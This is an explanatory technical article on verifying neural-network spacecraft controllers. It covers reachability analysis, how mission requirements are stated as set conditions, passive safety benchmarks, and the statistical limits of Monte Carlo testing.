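# Verifying neural network controllers for spacecraft guidance: reachability analysis and Monte Carlo testing

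## Neural network controllers for spacecraft and what verifying them means

A neural network controller for a spacecraft is a trained function that takes the vehicle's state (its position and velocity, and sometimes its mass or orientation) and returns a command for the thrusters or reaction wheels. Verifying the controller means proving that every flight it controls from a given region of starting states meets a requirement, such as staying clear of a space station until the vehicle has slowed down. Engineers more often test a controller by Monte Carlo simulation, in which they draw starting states at random, simulate a flight from each and count the failures. Reachability analysis instead computes bounds that cover every flight from the region.

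### Guidance, control and why one network might do both

Guidance means choosing a path and a thrust schedule to reach the target, and control means keeping the vehicle on that path when the engine or the gravity model is slightly off. Classical designs separate the two. Engineers compute an optimal trajectory on the ground, and a simple onboard controller tracks it. If the vehicle strays, the controller steers it back to the original path, even when a different path would now use less propellant.

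Model predictive control avoids this by repeatedly solving a new optimisation problem on board, which takes a lot of computation. A minimum-fuel or minimum-time trajectory is the solution of an optimal control problem. The usual method, Pontryagin's maximum principle, turns that problem into a search for the right starting values of auxiliary variables called costates. The solver guesses these values, integrates the motion forward, measures how far the end point lies from the target, and corrects the guess. This search can fail, which makes it a poor method to depend on during a descent. For a 38-minute minimum-fuel landing on the asteroid Psyche, Origer and Izzo (2024), in *Closing the gap*, first solved a smoothed version of the problem and then removed the smoothing in stages, because the true problem is very hard to solve without a good first guess.

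A neural network controller moves the hard computation to the ground. When neither the equations of motion nor the cost function depends on clock time, the optimal command depends only on the spacecraft's current state. A fixed function, the optimal feedback u\*(x), therefore maps states to optimal commands, and a network can approximate it. *Selected Trends in Artificial Intelligence for Space Applications* (Izzo, Meoni and colleagues, 2022) describes how such a network, called a guidance and control network or G&CNET, replaces the separate guidance and control stages and sends commands straight to the actuators. The onboard computer only has to do a few matrix multiplications. *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) reports that one evaluation of a satellite attitude controller of similar scale took about 38 milliseconds on a 40 MHz microcontroller, without special effort to optimize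 the code, in a control loop that runs once a second.

Izzo, Tailor and Vasileiou (2018), in *On the stability analysis of deep neural network representations*, point out that after a disturbance, a G&CNET flies the spacecraft along a new path from wherever it now is, rather than steering it back to the original path. The standard proof in control theory, which shows that tracking errors shrink to zero, therefore does not apply.

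### Training by imitation and by trial and error

G&CNETs are usually trained by imitation, or behavioural cloning. For a transfer from the asteroid belt to a planet on a circular orbit closer to the Sun, Origer and Izzo began with a single optimal trajectory. They perturbed its final costates slightly and integrated the equations backward in time. Each perturbation gives another optimal trajectory with the same end point and a different start, using a fraction of the computation needed to solve from scratch. They generated 400,000 trajectories and sampled each at 100 points, giving 40 million pairs of state and optimal thrust direction. They then trained the network on these pairs by ordinary regression, with the loss 1 − cos θ, where θ is the angle between the network's thrust direction and the optimal one.

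The remaining errors are small, but they accumulate over a long flight, and the spacecraft arrives off target. The largest errors came in the last half year of the transfer, probably because the training data were thin there. Origer and Izzo then adjusted the weights a second time, using the derivatives of the final miss with respect to each weight. This cut the miss by 99% when they tuned on one trajectory, but by only 70% when they tuned on a batch of 500.

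Reinforcement learning does not require optimal trajectories. The network controls a simulated spacecraft, a reward function scores the outcome, and the training algorithm adjusts the network's weights to favor commands that score well. Djebko and colleagues gave a strong reward for holding the satellite within about 1° of its target orientation, a smaller one for turning toward it, and penalties for turning away or for spinning faster than 10° per second. The last stage of training ran for a billion simulated time steps, or about 32 years of flight at one command per second. They also varied the satellite's moments of inertia by up to 15%, so that the controller would still work on a real satellite that differed from the model.

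Imitation learning requires an optimal control problem that can be solved, and it ties the network to a known optimum. Reinforcement learning requires only a simulator, but the resulting behaviour depends on the details of the reward. This difference matters less for verification, because both methods produce a fixed function, N, and both optimise an average over the states encountered in training. A low average does not bound the error at the worst state.

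### Size, smoothness and sine activations

These networks are small, which matters for verification because any bound on a network's output has to account for every neuron. Origer, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Guidance & Control Networks*, used 2,435 parameters for the interplanetary transfer and 2,500 for the Psyche landing. (They describe both networks as having two hidden layers of 32 neurons, though the totals correspond to three layers of that width.) The transfer network in *Closing the gap* was larger, with three hidden layers of 128 neurons and so about 34,000 parameters. A docking controller used as a benchmark for verification tools has two hidden layers of 256 neurons, with 65,536 weights between those layers alone.

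The choice of activation function, the nonlinear function that a network applies to each number between its weight matrices, also matters. The most common one, ReLU, returns max(0, x) and has a kink at zero. Sitzmann, Martel and colleagues proposed using the sine instead in *Implicit Neural Representations with Periodic Activation Functions* (2020). Each hidden layer of their sinusoidal representation network, or SIREN, computes sin(Wx + b), where W is a matrix of weights and b a vector of offsets. The derivative of a sine is a cosine, or shifted sine, so every derivative of a SIREN is also a SIREN. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its second derivative is zero wherever it exists.

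Sitzmann and colleagues intended sine activations for images and three-dimensional shapes. Origer and Izzo (2024) applied them to spacecraft in *Guidance and Control Networks with Periodic Activation Functions* and found that imitation-trained G&CNETs became much more accurate with sines than with the usual activations. The advantage may not extend to reinforcement learning. In *Comparing Behavioural Cloning and Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Guidance and Control Networks* (2025), the imitation-trained networks use sines, but the reinforcement-trained ones use softplus, log(1 + eˣ), which is a rounded ReLU. Softplus was chosen because earlier work had found that sine networks generalise less well under reinforcement learning.

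Smoothness matters because one family of verification methods describes a bundle of trajectories with a Taylor polynomial whose coefficients are derivatives along a single reference trajectory, so those derivatives must exist. Izzo and colleagues note in their stability paper that a network has as many continuous derivatives as the least smooth of its activation functions. Sine, softplus and tanh have continuous derivatives of every order. ReLU has a kink, and a polynomial built on one side of it doesn't capture the other side. *High-order expansion of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations flows* (Izzo, Origer and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses activations that make the controlled motion differentiable everywhere.

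A smooth network can still be hard to approximate with a polynomial. The weights in a sine layer act as frequencies, so large weights make the output oscillate quickly, and a polynomial then stays accurate only over a small region. Fuel-optimal landing causes a similar problem because the ideal throttle jumps between zero and full, which a smooth network can only approximate with a very steep ramp.

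### What has flown

Learned controllers have flown very little. Lu, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy*, reviewed 203 application papers, leaving out networks trained by imitation. Three of the papers report on-orbit trials, covering two demonstrations. On 27 May 2025, a network trained by reinforcement learning flew Astrobee, a cube-shaped robot propelled by fans, inside the International Space Station. Chapin, Stewart and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer (APIARY)*, report eight manoeuvres in about seven minutes. The first docking attempt failed when the position error passed a preset threshold and the software switched to Astrobee's standard controller, which held the robot in place. A human operator started a second attempt, which succeeded. The other demonstration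 was on InnoCube, a 4.2 kg satellite launched in January 2025. Djebko and colleagues first used a network to turn it to a commanded orientation on 30 October 2025, and on 17 December they ran seven manoeuvres in a row. All seven settled to within 1° on every axis, compared with three of seven for the satellite's ordinary controller, though that controller had not been tuned for high performance and its designers offer it only as a reference point. Neither demonstration involved an orbital transfer, a landing or a rendezvous with another spacecraft. Both teams relied on runtime limits and a fallback for safety, and Chapin and colleagues leave verifiable safety guarantees to future research.

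### The closed loop

Without a controller, the motion of a spacecraft obeys an equation ẋ = f(x, u). Here x is the state, ẋ its rate of change and u the command. Put the network in charge, so that u = N(x), and the equation becomes

ẋ = f(x, N(x)).

The spacecraft and its controller, taken as one system, form a closed loop. *Memristor-Based Neural Network Accelerators for Space Applications* (Rudge, Dold and colleagues, 2025) describes how the network's output changes the spacecraft's state, which in turn changes the network's input. Flight software usually evaluates the network at fixed intervals and holds the command constant in between, a scheme called sample-and-hold.

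What f looks like depends on the mission. For rendezvous with a target in a circular orbit, the standard choice is the Clohessy–Wiltshire equations. Put the origin at the target. For these equations only, let x, y and z be coordinates: x points away from the planet, y along the direction of flight and z out of the orbital plane. Let n be the target's orbital rate in radians per second, and a₁, a₂, a₃ the accelerations from the chaser's thrusters. For separations that are small next to the radius of the orbit,

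ẍ = 3n²x + 2nẏ + a₁,  ÿ = −2nẋ + a₂,  z̈ = −n²z + a₃.

The term 3n²x arises because gravity is slightly weaker farther out and the centrifugal acceleration from the rotating frame is slightly stronger. The two terms in 2n are Coriolis terms, and −n²z is the chaser's acceleration back toward the orbital plane. The equations are linear, but a neural network computes the control accelerations, so the closed loop is nonlinear.

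They also produce some unintuitive motion. If the chaser trails the target on the same orbit and fires its thrusters briefly to gain 0.1 metres per second toward it, the chaser moves closer at first. But the burn also raises its orbit, and a higher orbit takes longer. After one 90-minute revolution, the chaser is about 1.6 kilometres farther behind the target than when it started.

A low-thrust transfer takes months or years because electric engines push so weakly, though they need far less propellant than chemical engines for the same change in velocity. *Pretrained Approximators for Low-Thrust Trajectory Cost and Reachability* (Zhang, Acciarini and colleagues, 2026) lists Deep Space 1, Hayabusa, BepiColombo and Psyche among the missions that have used electric engines. The plan for such a flight is a continuous steering law, whereas a chemical mission needs only a handful of burns. In the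 asteroid-belt example, the engine supplies an acceleration of 0.1 millimetres per second squared for 4.62 years, which changes the velocity by roughly 14.6 kilometres per second. At one command an hour, the flight would require about 40,000 commands.

### Reachable sets, enclosures and three verdicts

The reachable set is every state that the closed loop can reach from the given starting states. If boats with the same autopilot set out from a small patch of water, their reachable set is all the water that any of them could ever cross. There are infinitely many possible tracks, and nobody can draw the exact outline of the set. Reachability analysis therefore computes an enclosure, a larger set that certainly contains the reachable set. The enclosure's conservatism is the extra space it includes that the system can never reach.

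A verification attempt has three possible outcomes. The controller is *verified* if the computed reachable set, which encloses every trajectory the spacecraft could follow from the allowed starting states, does not touch the unsafe region. It is *falsified* if someone finds a starting state whose trajectory enters the unsafe region, and that trajectory is the counterexample. The result is *unknown* if the reachable set overlaps the unsafe region but nobody has found such a trajectory. The computed set may be too loose, or the search may have missed an unsafe trajectory, and you can't tell which from the set alone.

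A verification method is sound if its "safe" verdict is guaranteed for the mathematical model under analysis. Simulating a thousand trajectories, drawing a boundary around them and adding a margin by eye is not a sound method. The boundary may well be in the right place, but nothing rules out a trajectory between two of the simulated ones that strays outside it. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controllers* (2024), a European Space Agency project page, makes the same criticism of random sampling. It also shows a more useful form of answer, a map of starting states for relative motion divided into patches. A patch is green when every trajectory from it meets the mission's tolerances. The verdict can therefore differ from patch to patch, and most practical results have this mixed form.

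A soundness guarantee applies only to the model. If f omits a thruster fault or sensor lag, the proof does not account for it. The network on the spacecraft can also differ from the one in the model. Rudge and colleagues simulated G&CNETs on analogue memristor chips, which store each weight as an electrical conductance, and found that sine-activated networks were strongly sensitive to faulty devices and to drift in the stored values, so a proof about the intended weights would not cover those chips.

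### Why one check of the network is not enough

Some tools take a region of inputs and bound a network's output over it. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* (2023) includes plots in which a computed set covers a dense cloud of actual outputs, for networks with up to ten hidden layers. Such bounds can show that the command is sensible for every state in the region, but this alone does not show that the controller is safe. Lu and colleagues ask that formal verification distinguish properties of the network from properties of the whole closed-loop system.

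In the trailing chaser example, "when the target is ahead, thrust toward it" is a property of the network, and a tool could prove it for every state in the region. A chaser whose controller has that property can still end up 1.6 kilometres farther away, because whether a command is good depends on the orbital dynamics and the network's next commands.

Classical control theory offers a test of the closed loop near the target, provided the target is an equilibrium. Linearising the loop there gives the matrix A = ∂f/∂x + (∂f/∂u)(∂N/∂x). If every eigenvalue of A has a negative real part, small disturbances die out. Izzo and colleagues apply this test to a simulated quadcopter that flies to a hover. But the test does not determine how small the disturbances must be, and it does not cover the flight before arrival, which can last minutes or years.

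So the analysis has to follow the states through time. Each command moves them to a new region, which needs a new bound on the network's output. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) first bounds the command in each small cell of the state space, then uses model checking, an exhaustive analysis of how the system can move from cell to cell.

The analysis becomes more conservative when bounds are chained from one step to the next. Suppose a toy vehicle on a line moves by 0.1 times its command at each step, and its controller commands −x, where x is the position. Each step multiplies the position by 0.9, so a vehicle that starts between −1 and 1 metre moves steadily toward zero. A careless analysis bounds the position and the command separately. If the position lies in [−1, 1], the command also lies in [−1, 1], so the next position lies in [−1.1,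 1.1]. This bound is correct but too loose to be useful, because it allows a vehicle at the right-hand edge to receive the command meant for the left-hand edge, which never happens. After 50 steps, the true positions all lie within about 5 millimetres of zero, while the bound has grown to 117 metres either way. If there were a wall 2 metres from the origin, the verdict would be *unknown*, even though the vehicle could never reach it.

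## Turning a mission requirement into a question about sets

Reachability analysis can only answer a question that someone has stated exactly. "The controller shall bring the chaser safely to the station" leaves open where the chaser starts, how long the analysis runs, which errors count and what "safely" means. A verifiable requirement settles those points. Let X₀ be the region of starting states, T the time horizon, W the set of disturbances and U the unsafe region. A typical requirement then reads:

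for every starting state in X₀, every disturbance in W and every time t from 0 to T, the state x(t) lies outside U.

If R(t) is the reachable set at time t, the requirement holds exactly when R(t) and U have no point in common at any time up to T.

### Starting states, time horizon and disturbances

The starting region should cover every state in which the controller might take over, but analysts often choose a much narrower one. *Sample-Free Safety Assessment of Neural Network Controllers via Taylor Methods* (Evans and Armellin, 2026) studies a network that steers a chaser to a target under the two-dimensional Clohessy–Wiltshire equations. The starting region is a rectangle of 110 by 300 metres, roughly 700 metres from the target, and every flight begins with exactly the planned velocity. The paper's second case, a transfer from Earth to Mars, allows position errors of up to 125,000 km along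 two axes and 25,000 km along the third, but no error in velocity or mass.

A spacecraft whose velocity is off by a millimetre per second lies outside both regions, so the verdicts don't cover it. An uncorrected error of 1 cm/s, a tenth of the burn in the trailing-chaser example, moves the chaser about 160 metres in one revolution, more than the largest position error along either side of the rectangle. The network may well correct such an error, but proving that it does would require a region that also includes a range of velocities, and each extra dimension increases the computation needed.

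Shrinking the region is also the easiest way to get a proof. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe a yearly friendly competition in which four tools tackled 12 problems with neural network controllers. The tool CORA verified one problem, balancing a pole on a moving cart, only after its developers had cut the starting region to 40% of its width in each of four dimensions, or 2.6% of its original volume. A "verified" result therefore means little unless the starting region is also given.

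These tools need a finite time horizon, and their verdicts apply only up to that horizon. Evans and Armellin stop their rendezvous at 4 hours, longer than the planned flight time of 3.34 hours, so that late arrivals still count. The competition's spacecraft docking problem stops after 40 seconds. The chaser starts at least 99 metres from the target, and with a speed limit of about half a metre per second or less, it can cover at most about 20 metres in that time. A proof would therefore cover only the beginning of an approach, not the docking itself.

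Disturbances are anything the controller doesn't set, such as thrust errors, sensor noise, unmodelled gravity or the time an engine fails. Evans and Armellin include none, so the starting position determines the whole flight. The competition's model of a wheeled vehicle adds an unknown acceleration error of up to 0.0001 in either direction, and the vehicle must reach its goal whatever values the error takes.

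An aircraft problem from the same competition shows most clearly how much this choice matters. A set of networks advises a pilot to climb or descend, and the pilot picks an acceleration from a permitted set. The full requirement covers every possible pick. Because some tools cannot track them all, the rules also allow two simpler versions. In the first, the pilot always picks the middle acceleration, and in the second, always the one that brings the two aircraft closer. For an aircraft that starts out descending at 22.5 feet per second, CORA verified the controller in the first version and falsified it in the second, using the same networks and starting states.

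### Every moment, a fixed time, or an event

Speed limits and keep-out zones must hold at every moment up to the horizon, so the enclosure must cover the time between computation steps as well as the steps themselves. Other requirements apply only during a time window. For example, the angle of one of the competition's pendulums must stay between 0 and 1 radian from 0.5 to 1 second after the start.

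A condition at a fixed time T concerns only the set R(T), which must lie entirely inside the goal region G. The competition's navigation problem combines this with a condition that must hold at every moment. A robot must avoid an obstacle for 6 seconds and be in the goal region at the end.

Requiring flights to reach the goal at a fixed time works badly for transfers and landings, because flights from different starting states reach the same point at different times. Suppose two spacecraft approach Mars at 296 m/s relative to the planet, and both will arrive as planned, one a day after the other. At any given time they are about 26,000 km apart. R(t) therefore extends at least that far along the track and may never fit entirely inside the goal region, even though every flight passes through it. The same problem occurs on a smaller scale in landings, where a vehicle descending at 15 m/s and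 running one second early is 15 metres lower than one on schedule, which puts it outside an altitude tolerance of 5 metres.

The remedy is to compare flights at the same event instead of the same time. An event is a condition e(x) = 0 on the state, such as "the altitude is 1 km" or "the distance to the target has stopped shrinking". The event map F takes a starting state to the state where its flight meets the condition, and the requirement becomes that F(x₀) lies in G for every x₀ in X₀. Izzo and colleagues point out that a fixed time T is the special case e = t − T.

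The event often marks a handover. Origer and colleagues end their interplanetary analysis at the target planet's sphere of influence, the region in which the planet's gravity dominates, which they give a radius of 924,000 km. They expect a different guidance scheme to take over there and correct the accumulated errors with a couple of high-thrust burns. Evans and Armellin use the sphere of influence of Mars, with a radius of 577,000 km, and limit the spacecraft's speed relative to Mars on entry. They sampled 10,000 optimal trajectories, took the highest entry speed, 296.25 m/s, and added 10%, so they count a flight as "safe" if it enters at no more than about 326 m/s. This limit tests how close the network comes to optimal behaviour, whereas a mission would more likely base its limit on what the next stage of guidance can handle.

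Event conditions bring some difficulties of their own:

- The event may never happen. A spacecraft that misses Mars has no entry speed at all, so the requirement needs a deadline as well. Evans and Armellin allow 1,336.6 days, 1.2 times the planned flight time.
- The event may happen for the wrong reason. Origer and colleagues noticed that a spacecraft their landing network could no longer handle would still hit the asteroid eventually, and so would still cross the 1 km altitude. They added a speed limit of 15 m/s to tell a controlled descent from a fall.
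- The event needs a formula, and an irregular asteroid doesn't have a simple one. Origer and colleagues trained a second network, with only 56 parameters, to represent the surface 1 km above Psyche. The tolerance of 5 metres in their altitude requirement stands for the error of that network.

Using closest approach avoids the problem of the missing event, since every flight of finite length has a closest point. But a condition at closest approach covers only one instant, so the chaser could meet it after flying through a keep-out zone. A rendezvous requirement therefore normally also needs a condition that must hold at every moment.

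### Worst case or percentage

All the requirements so far are worst-case requirements, which a single bad starting state is enough to violate. Engineers also write percentage requirements, like the 95% and 99% that Origer and colleagues and Izzo and colleagues set for their landings. Reachability analysis can prove worst-case requirements, which sampling can only refute. For percentage requirements, Monte Carlo testing estimates the percentage achieved.

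The percentage of flights that succeed also depends on how likely each starting state is, which a range alone doesn't specify. The two landing requirements give ranges of error but no distribution, and both teams assumed that all values in the range were equally likely. Suppose a controller tolerates position errors along one axis up to 20 metres and fails beyond that, and the stated range is ±25 metres. If all errors in the range are equally likely, 20% of flights fail and the controller misses a 95% requirement. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 8.3 metres, a third of the 25-metre limit, fewer than 2% fail and the controller meets the requirement.

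Set-based results can still give a lower bound on the success rate. If an analyst divides the starting region into patches, and the verified patches together contain 96% of the probability, then at least 96% of flights succeed. The true rate may be much higher if flights from many of the undecided patches also succeed.

A mission can need both kinds. *Passively Safe Convex Guidance for Cislunar Rendezvous and Proximity Operations* (2026) plans approaches that avoid a collision if the spacecraft can no longer manoeuvre. It also requires 99% confidence that the chaser will satisfy a docking-cone constraint after its last burn before the keep-out sphere.

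### Passive safety

A trajectory is passively safe if the chaser could lose all thrust at any point along it and still miss the target. In 2005 NASA's DART spacecraft used too much propellant on its way to the MUBLCOM satellite. It ran out about 11 hours into a 24-hour mission, began to abort, and collided with the satellite. Chan and Mitra recount the accident as a reason for formal verification in *Verifying safety of an autonomous spacecraft rendezvous mission* (2017).

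Passive safety involves two times, the moment of failure and the time spent drifting afterwards. *Successive Convexification for Passively-Safe Spacecraft Rendezvous on Near Rectilinear Halo Orbit* (2025) requires the chaser to avoid the target for every failure time and for every drift time up to a set limit, with a margin for uncertainty. After the failure, the chaser's motion follows ẋ = f(x, 0), so the controller affects only the state the chaser is in when the failure occurs. One can therefore compute, backward from the target, the set of all states that would drift into it within the time limit. Passive safety then requires the chaser to treat this set as a keep-out zone at every moment of powered flight.

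This requirement is hard to meet close to the target. *A Comparative Study of MINLP and MPVC Formulations* (2025) describes a weaker one, active safety, which allows the chaser to escape using its remaining thrusters after a partial failure. The study switches between the two requirements at a set distance from the target.

Chan and Mitra turned passive safety into a benchmark that verification tools still use. A 500 kg chaser starts 900 metres below and 400 metres behind a target in geostationary orbit, with an uncertainty of 25 metres each way in position and no relative velocity. Its controller is not a neural network. It is a linear quadratic regulator, which multiplies the position and velocity by a fixed matrix to get the thrust, with one matrix beyond 100 metres and another within. The requirements, over 4 hours, are:

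- thrust of at most 10 newtons along each axis;
- within 100 metres, a speed of at most 5 cm/s and a position inside a 60° cone in front of the target;
- after a loss of thrust at any moment between 120 and 125 minutes, no contact with a small box around the target.

The box extends only about 0.1 metres from the centre, but real targets measure between 1 and 100 metres, according to Chan and Mitra. A small box also makes it risky to check the drift only at separate instants, as *Safe and Optimal N-Spacecraft Swarm Reconfiguration in Non-Keplerian Cislunar Orbits* (2025) does when it plans trajectories. A chaser moving at 5 cm/s crosses a 0.2-metre box in 4 seconds, so a check every 10 seconds could miss the collision.

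With linear equations of motion, the existing tool SpaceEx and Chan and Mitra's own program both proved the collision requirement within seconds. A third tool, C2E2, returned *unknown* because its bounds grew too fast during the unpowered drift. Chan and Mitra's method gathers all the states from which the drift might begin into one set, which becomes too large if the failure window is long, so they kept each window to 5 minutes or less. They covered longer periods with many short windows and mapped the starting positions, colouring each by the latest failure for which the flight was still proved safe. From the standard starting position, the proof covered a loss of thrust at any time in the 4 hours. From a position 200 metres below and 900 metres behind, it covered only failures in the first 100 minutes.

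Small changes in how a requirement is stated can change whether a controller meets it. Chan and Mitra reported the 5 cm/s speed limit as proved. Althoff (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Linear Dynamics*, gives the same benchmark a limit of 5.5 cm/s, because a counterexample shows that the controller breaks the original one. The difference may come from how the limit is drawn. The tools need regions with straight edges, so they replace the circle of permitted velocities with an octagon. An octagon drawn around a circle of radius 5 cm/s reaches 5.4 cm/s at its corners, so a proof for that octagon would not rule out every speed above 5 cm/s. Althoff's version puts the octagon inside the circle, which can only make the requirement stricter.

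These requirements do not depend on the controller being linear, so an engineer could replace the matrix with a neural network and leave the requirements unchanged. The proofs would no longer apply, though, because they rely on linear motion within each phase of the flight.

### A tolerance that came out too loose

The same kind of slip can happen in a single formula. For their rendezvous case, Evans and Armellin wanted the chaser to arrive within 5 metres of the target and within 0.01 m/s of its velocity. They combined the two tolerances into one number. If r is the distance to the target in metres and v the relative speed in metres per second, then

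L = ½(r²/5² + v²/0.01²).

The event is the moment during the flight when L is smallest, and the flight is acceptable if L ≤ 1 at that moment.

When r = 5 and v = 0.01, each fraction equals 1, so L = ½(1 + 1) = 1 and a flight exactly at both tolerances just passes. A flight can also exceed one tolerance if its error in the other quantity is small enough. When v = 0, the condition becomes r² ≤ 50, or r ≤ 7.07 metres, so a chaser that stops 7 metres from the target passes even though it misses the position tolerance by 2 metres. Similarly, a chaser exactly at the target passes with a relative speed of up to 0.0141 m/s.

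Every flight that meets both tolerances has L ≤ 1, but a flight can have L ≤ 1 without meeting both. In the four-dimensional space of positions and velocities, the states with L ≤ 1 fill exactly twice the volume of the states that meet the tolerances. Passing this test therefore guarantees a patch of starting states no better than 7.07 metres and 0.0141 m/s, unless the computed bound on L is well below 1.

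There are two easy repairs. One is to lower the threshold to L ≤ ½, which ensures r ≤ 5 and v ≤ 0.01 but rejects some acceptable flights, including those near both limits. The other is to keep the limits separate and require r² ≤ 5² and v² ≤ 0.01² at the event.

| Test | Largest miss when v = 0 | Largest speed when r = 0 | Flight at exactly 5 m and 0.01 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| L ≤ 1 | 7.07 m | 0.0141 m/s | passes |
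| L ≤ ½ | 5 m | 0.01 m/s | fails |
| separate limits | 5 m | 0.01 m/s | passes |

Separate limits match the stated tolerance and require little extra computation. Both r² and v² are polynomials in the state, so the method that bounds L can bound each of them from the same event map. L can still define the event. The test would then reject a good flight if it broke one limit at the moment when L is smallest, even though it met both a little earlier or later. That error is conservative, whereas a flight can satisfy L ≤ 1 and still miss the tolerance.

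## What Monte Carlo testing can and cannot establish

A Monte Carlo test of a controller runs N simulated flights, each with an independently drawn starting state and disturbances. The unknown quantity is p, the probability that another flight drawn the same way would fail.

### From clean runs to a failure rate

Suppose all N runs succeed. One run succeeds with probability 1 − p, so all N succeed with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. If p is large, a clean campaign would be a surprising piece of luck. To turn this into a bound, choose a small risk β, such as 5%, and find the failure probability at which a clean campaign would happen only that often:

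(1 − p)ᴺ = β, which gives p = 1 − β^(1/N).

If p were higher, a campaign with no failures would be even less likely. The engineer can therefore state, with confidence 1 − β, that the failure probability is at most 1 − β^(1/N). At 95% confidence, this bound is close to 3/N, because ln(0.05) is about −3.

With 95% confidence, 10,000 clean runs show that at most about 3 flights in 10,000 fail. Showing that at most one in a million fails takes about 3 million clean runs. If each simulation takes a second, that is five weeks of computing on one processor core, or less than an hour on a thousand cores. Raising the confidence level takes far fewer extra runs than lowering the bound on the failure rate. After N clean runs, going from 95% to 99.9% confidence only changes the bound from 3/N to about 7/N.

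The 95% confidence level describes the testing procedure. The controller's failure probability is fixed but unknown, and if it were above the bound, fewer than one test campaign in 20 would finish without a failure.

### When some runs fail

With k failures in N runs, the same reasoning gives the Clopper–Pearson bound. It is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would occur with probability β:

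Σ C(N, j) pʲ (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ʲ = β, summed over j from 0 to k,

where C(N, j) is the number of ways to choose j runs out of N. When k = 0, only the term (1 − p)ᴺ remains.

Hanson and Beard, in *Applying Monte Carlo Simulation to Launch Vehicle Design and Requirements Verification*, consider 5 failures in 2,000 runs. The observed failure rate is 0.25%, but the upper bound on the true rate at 90% confidence is 0.463%. Accepting any design with 5 or fewer failures would be a poor test of a 0.25% limit, because a design with a true failure rate of 0.28% would pass about half the time.

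The engineer has to fix the number of runs, N, and the permitted number of failures, k, before starting. Adding runs until the failure count looks acceptable gives the controller more than one chance to pass, so the stated confidence no longer holds. A similar problem arises when developers retrain a network on the starting states where it failed. Rerunning those states mostly shows that the retraining worked on them, so the bound has to be computed from newly drawn states.

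### Sample sizes in agency practice

According to Hanson and Beard, NASA typically requires that a vehicle meet a condition in a given percentage of cases, with 10% "consumer risk", meaning a 10% chance of accepting a design that doesn't meet the requirement. *Control performance guidelines* (2010), a handbook from the European space standards body ECSS, takes a similar approach with 95% confidence. It recommends Monte Carlo campaigns when a requirement has to be met in only a fraction of cases, or when there are too many parameters to identify a single worst case by analysis.

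Both publish sample sizes for a 99.73% success requirement, which corresponds to three standard deviations either side of the mean of a bell curve:

| Failures allowed | Runs at 90% confidence (Hanson and Beard) | Runs at 95% confidence (ECSS) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 852 | 1,108 |
| 1 | 1,440 | 1,755 |
| 2 | 1,970 | 2,329 |
| 3 | 2,473 | 2,869 |

ECSS derives its required number of runs by assuming before the test that every failure rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely. This assumption makes little difference here, because the result is always exactly one run fewer than Clopper–Pearson requires at the same confidence.

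Running more simulations mainly reduces the chance of rejecting a good design. For a controller that fails 0.2% of the time, which is within the 0.27% limit, Hanson and Beard calculate that a test allowing 2 failures in 2,000 runs would reject it about 75% of the time, one allowing 44 in 20,000 would reject it about 25% of the time, and one allowing 509 in 200,000 would almost never reject it.

To show with 95% confidence that a controller meets the 95% and 99% landing requirements from the previous section, we need only 59 and 299 runs, respectively, with no failures. This takes very little computing.

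Research papers often use round numbers of runs instead. *AI-Augmented Model Predictive Control for Safe and Adaptive Rendezvous and Proximity Operations* (2026) simulates a spacecraft that must reach a target while avoiding a guard vehicle. It uses 1,000 runs for the main campaign and 25 per configuration to compare controllers. Even 25 successes out of 25 would be consistent with a failure rate as high as 11%. According to the paper, the campaign was not meant as a formal proof that the controller stays stable.

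### What 10,000 runs usually miss

Suppose every flight from some part of the starting region ends in a collision, and that part fills 1/100,000 of the region's volume. If the program draws starting states uniformly at random, the probability that 10,000 runs all miss that part is 0.99999^10,000, or about 90%. This is consistent with the bound, since 1 in 100,000 is well below 3 in 10,000. A 95% chance of drawing at least one starting state from that part takes about 300,000 runs.

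The size of such a region depends on the number of dimensions. In Evans and Armellin's rendezvous rectangle of 110 by 300 metres, it would be a third of a square metre. In a six-dimensional set of positions and velocities, it could be a box that spans 15% of the range of every variable. If position errors run to 25 metres either way, the box would be about 7 metres wide along each position axis. A controller that fails throughout a box this large has a substantial flaw, and nine out of ten campaigns would miss it.

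Monte Carlo simulation campaigns can measure how often fairly frequent problems occur, but they may miss rare combinations of parameters that are critical, according to an ESA project on worst-case analysis. NASA's *Monte Carlo Simulation*, a page on independent software testing for missions such as Parker Solar Probe and Europa Clipper, overstates the method's coverage when it describes an "exhaustive umbrella" of what-if scenarios.

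### Why engineers still rely on sampling

The bound does not depend on the number of state variables, the size of the network or the length of the flight. The same 1,109 runs without a failure support the claim, at 95% confidence, that the success probability is at least 99.73%, whether the simulator has two state variables or 200. By contrast, a grid with ten values per variable would need a million points for six variables.

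Sampling also works on almost any model or code that can be run. Set-based tools need equations they can bound, so analysts simplify the vehicle model until the tools can handle it. A simulator can include sensor noise, sloshing fuel, thrusters with a minimum pulse length and the fallback logic that takes over when the position error grows too large. It can also call the actual flight code. An ESA list of verification techniques describes loading automatically generated code onto the target processor and testing it against a detailed model of the vehicle. Such a test can expose a rounding error or a missed deadline that a proof about the network as designed would not cover.

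Sampling also adds no conservatism, so a safe controller passes every run, whereas reachability analysis with a loose enclosure can return *unknown* for the same controller. When a run fails, engineers can replay its starting state and disturbance history, which is much more useful for fixing the controller than an enclosure that overlaps the unsafe region. According to an ESA study of verification costs, large simulation campaigns are expensive but essential because they capture nonlinear effects that engineers can't easily identify beforehand.

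Sampling is the right method for testing whether a realistic vehicle meets a requirement stated as a percentage. People misinterpret the result when they read it as a claim about every state, or about a distribution other than the one they sampled.

### The distribution behind the percentage

The bound applies only to flights drawn from the program's own distribution. Suppose the program draws six navigation errors evenly between −3 and +3 standard deviations, while the real errors follow independent bell curves. Near zero, the bell curve is about 2.4 times as dense as the even distribution along each axis, or about 190 times as dense over all six. If the controller's failures were concentrated near the centre, a bound of 3 in 10,000 under even sampling would allow a real failure rate of almost 6%. A trained network is more likely to fail near the edges, where the real rate would be lower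 than the sampled one, but the clean runs don't establish where the failures are. The sample-size formula doesn't include the number of dimensions, but that number affects how far a wrong distribution can throw off the estimated failure rate.

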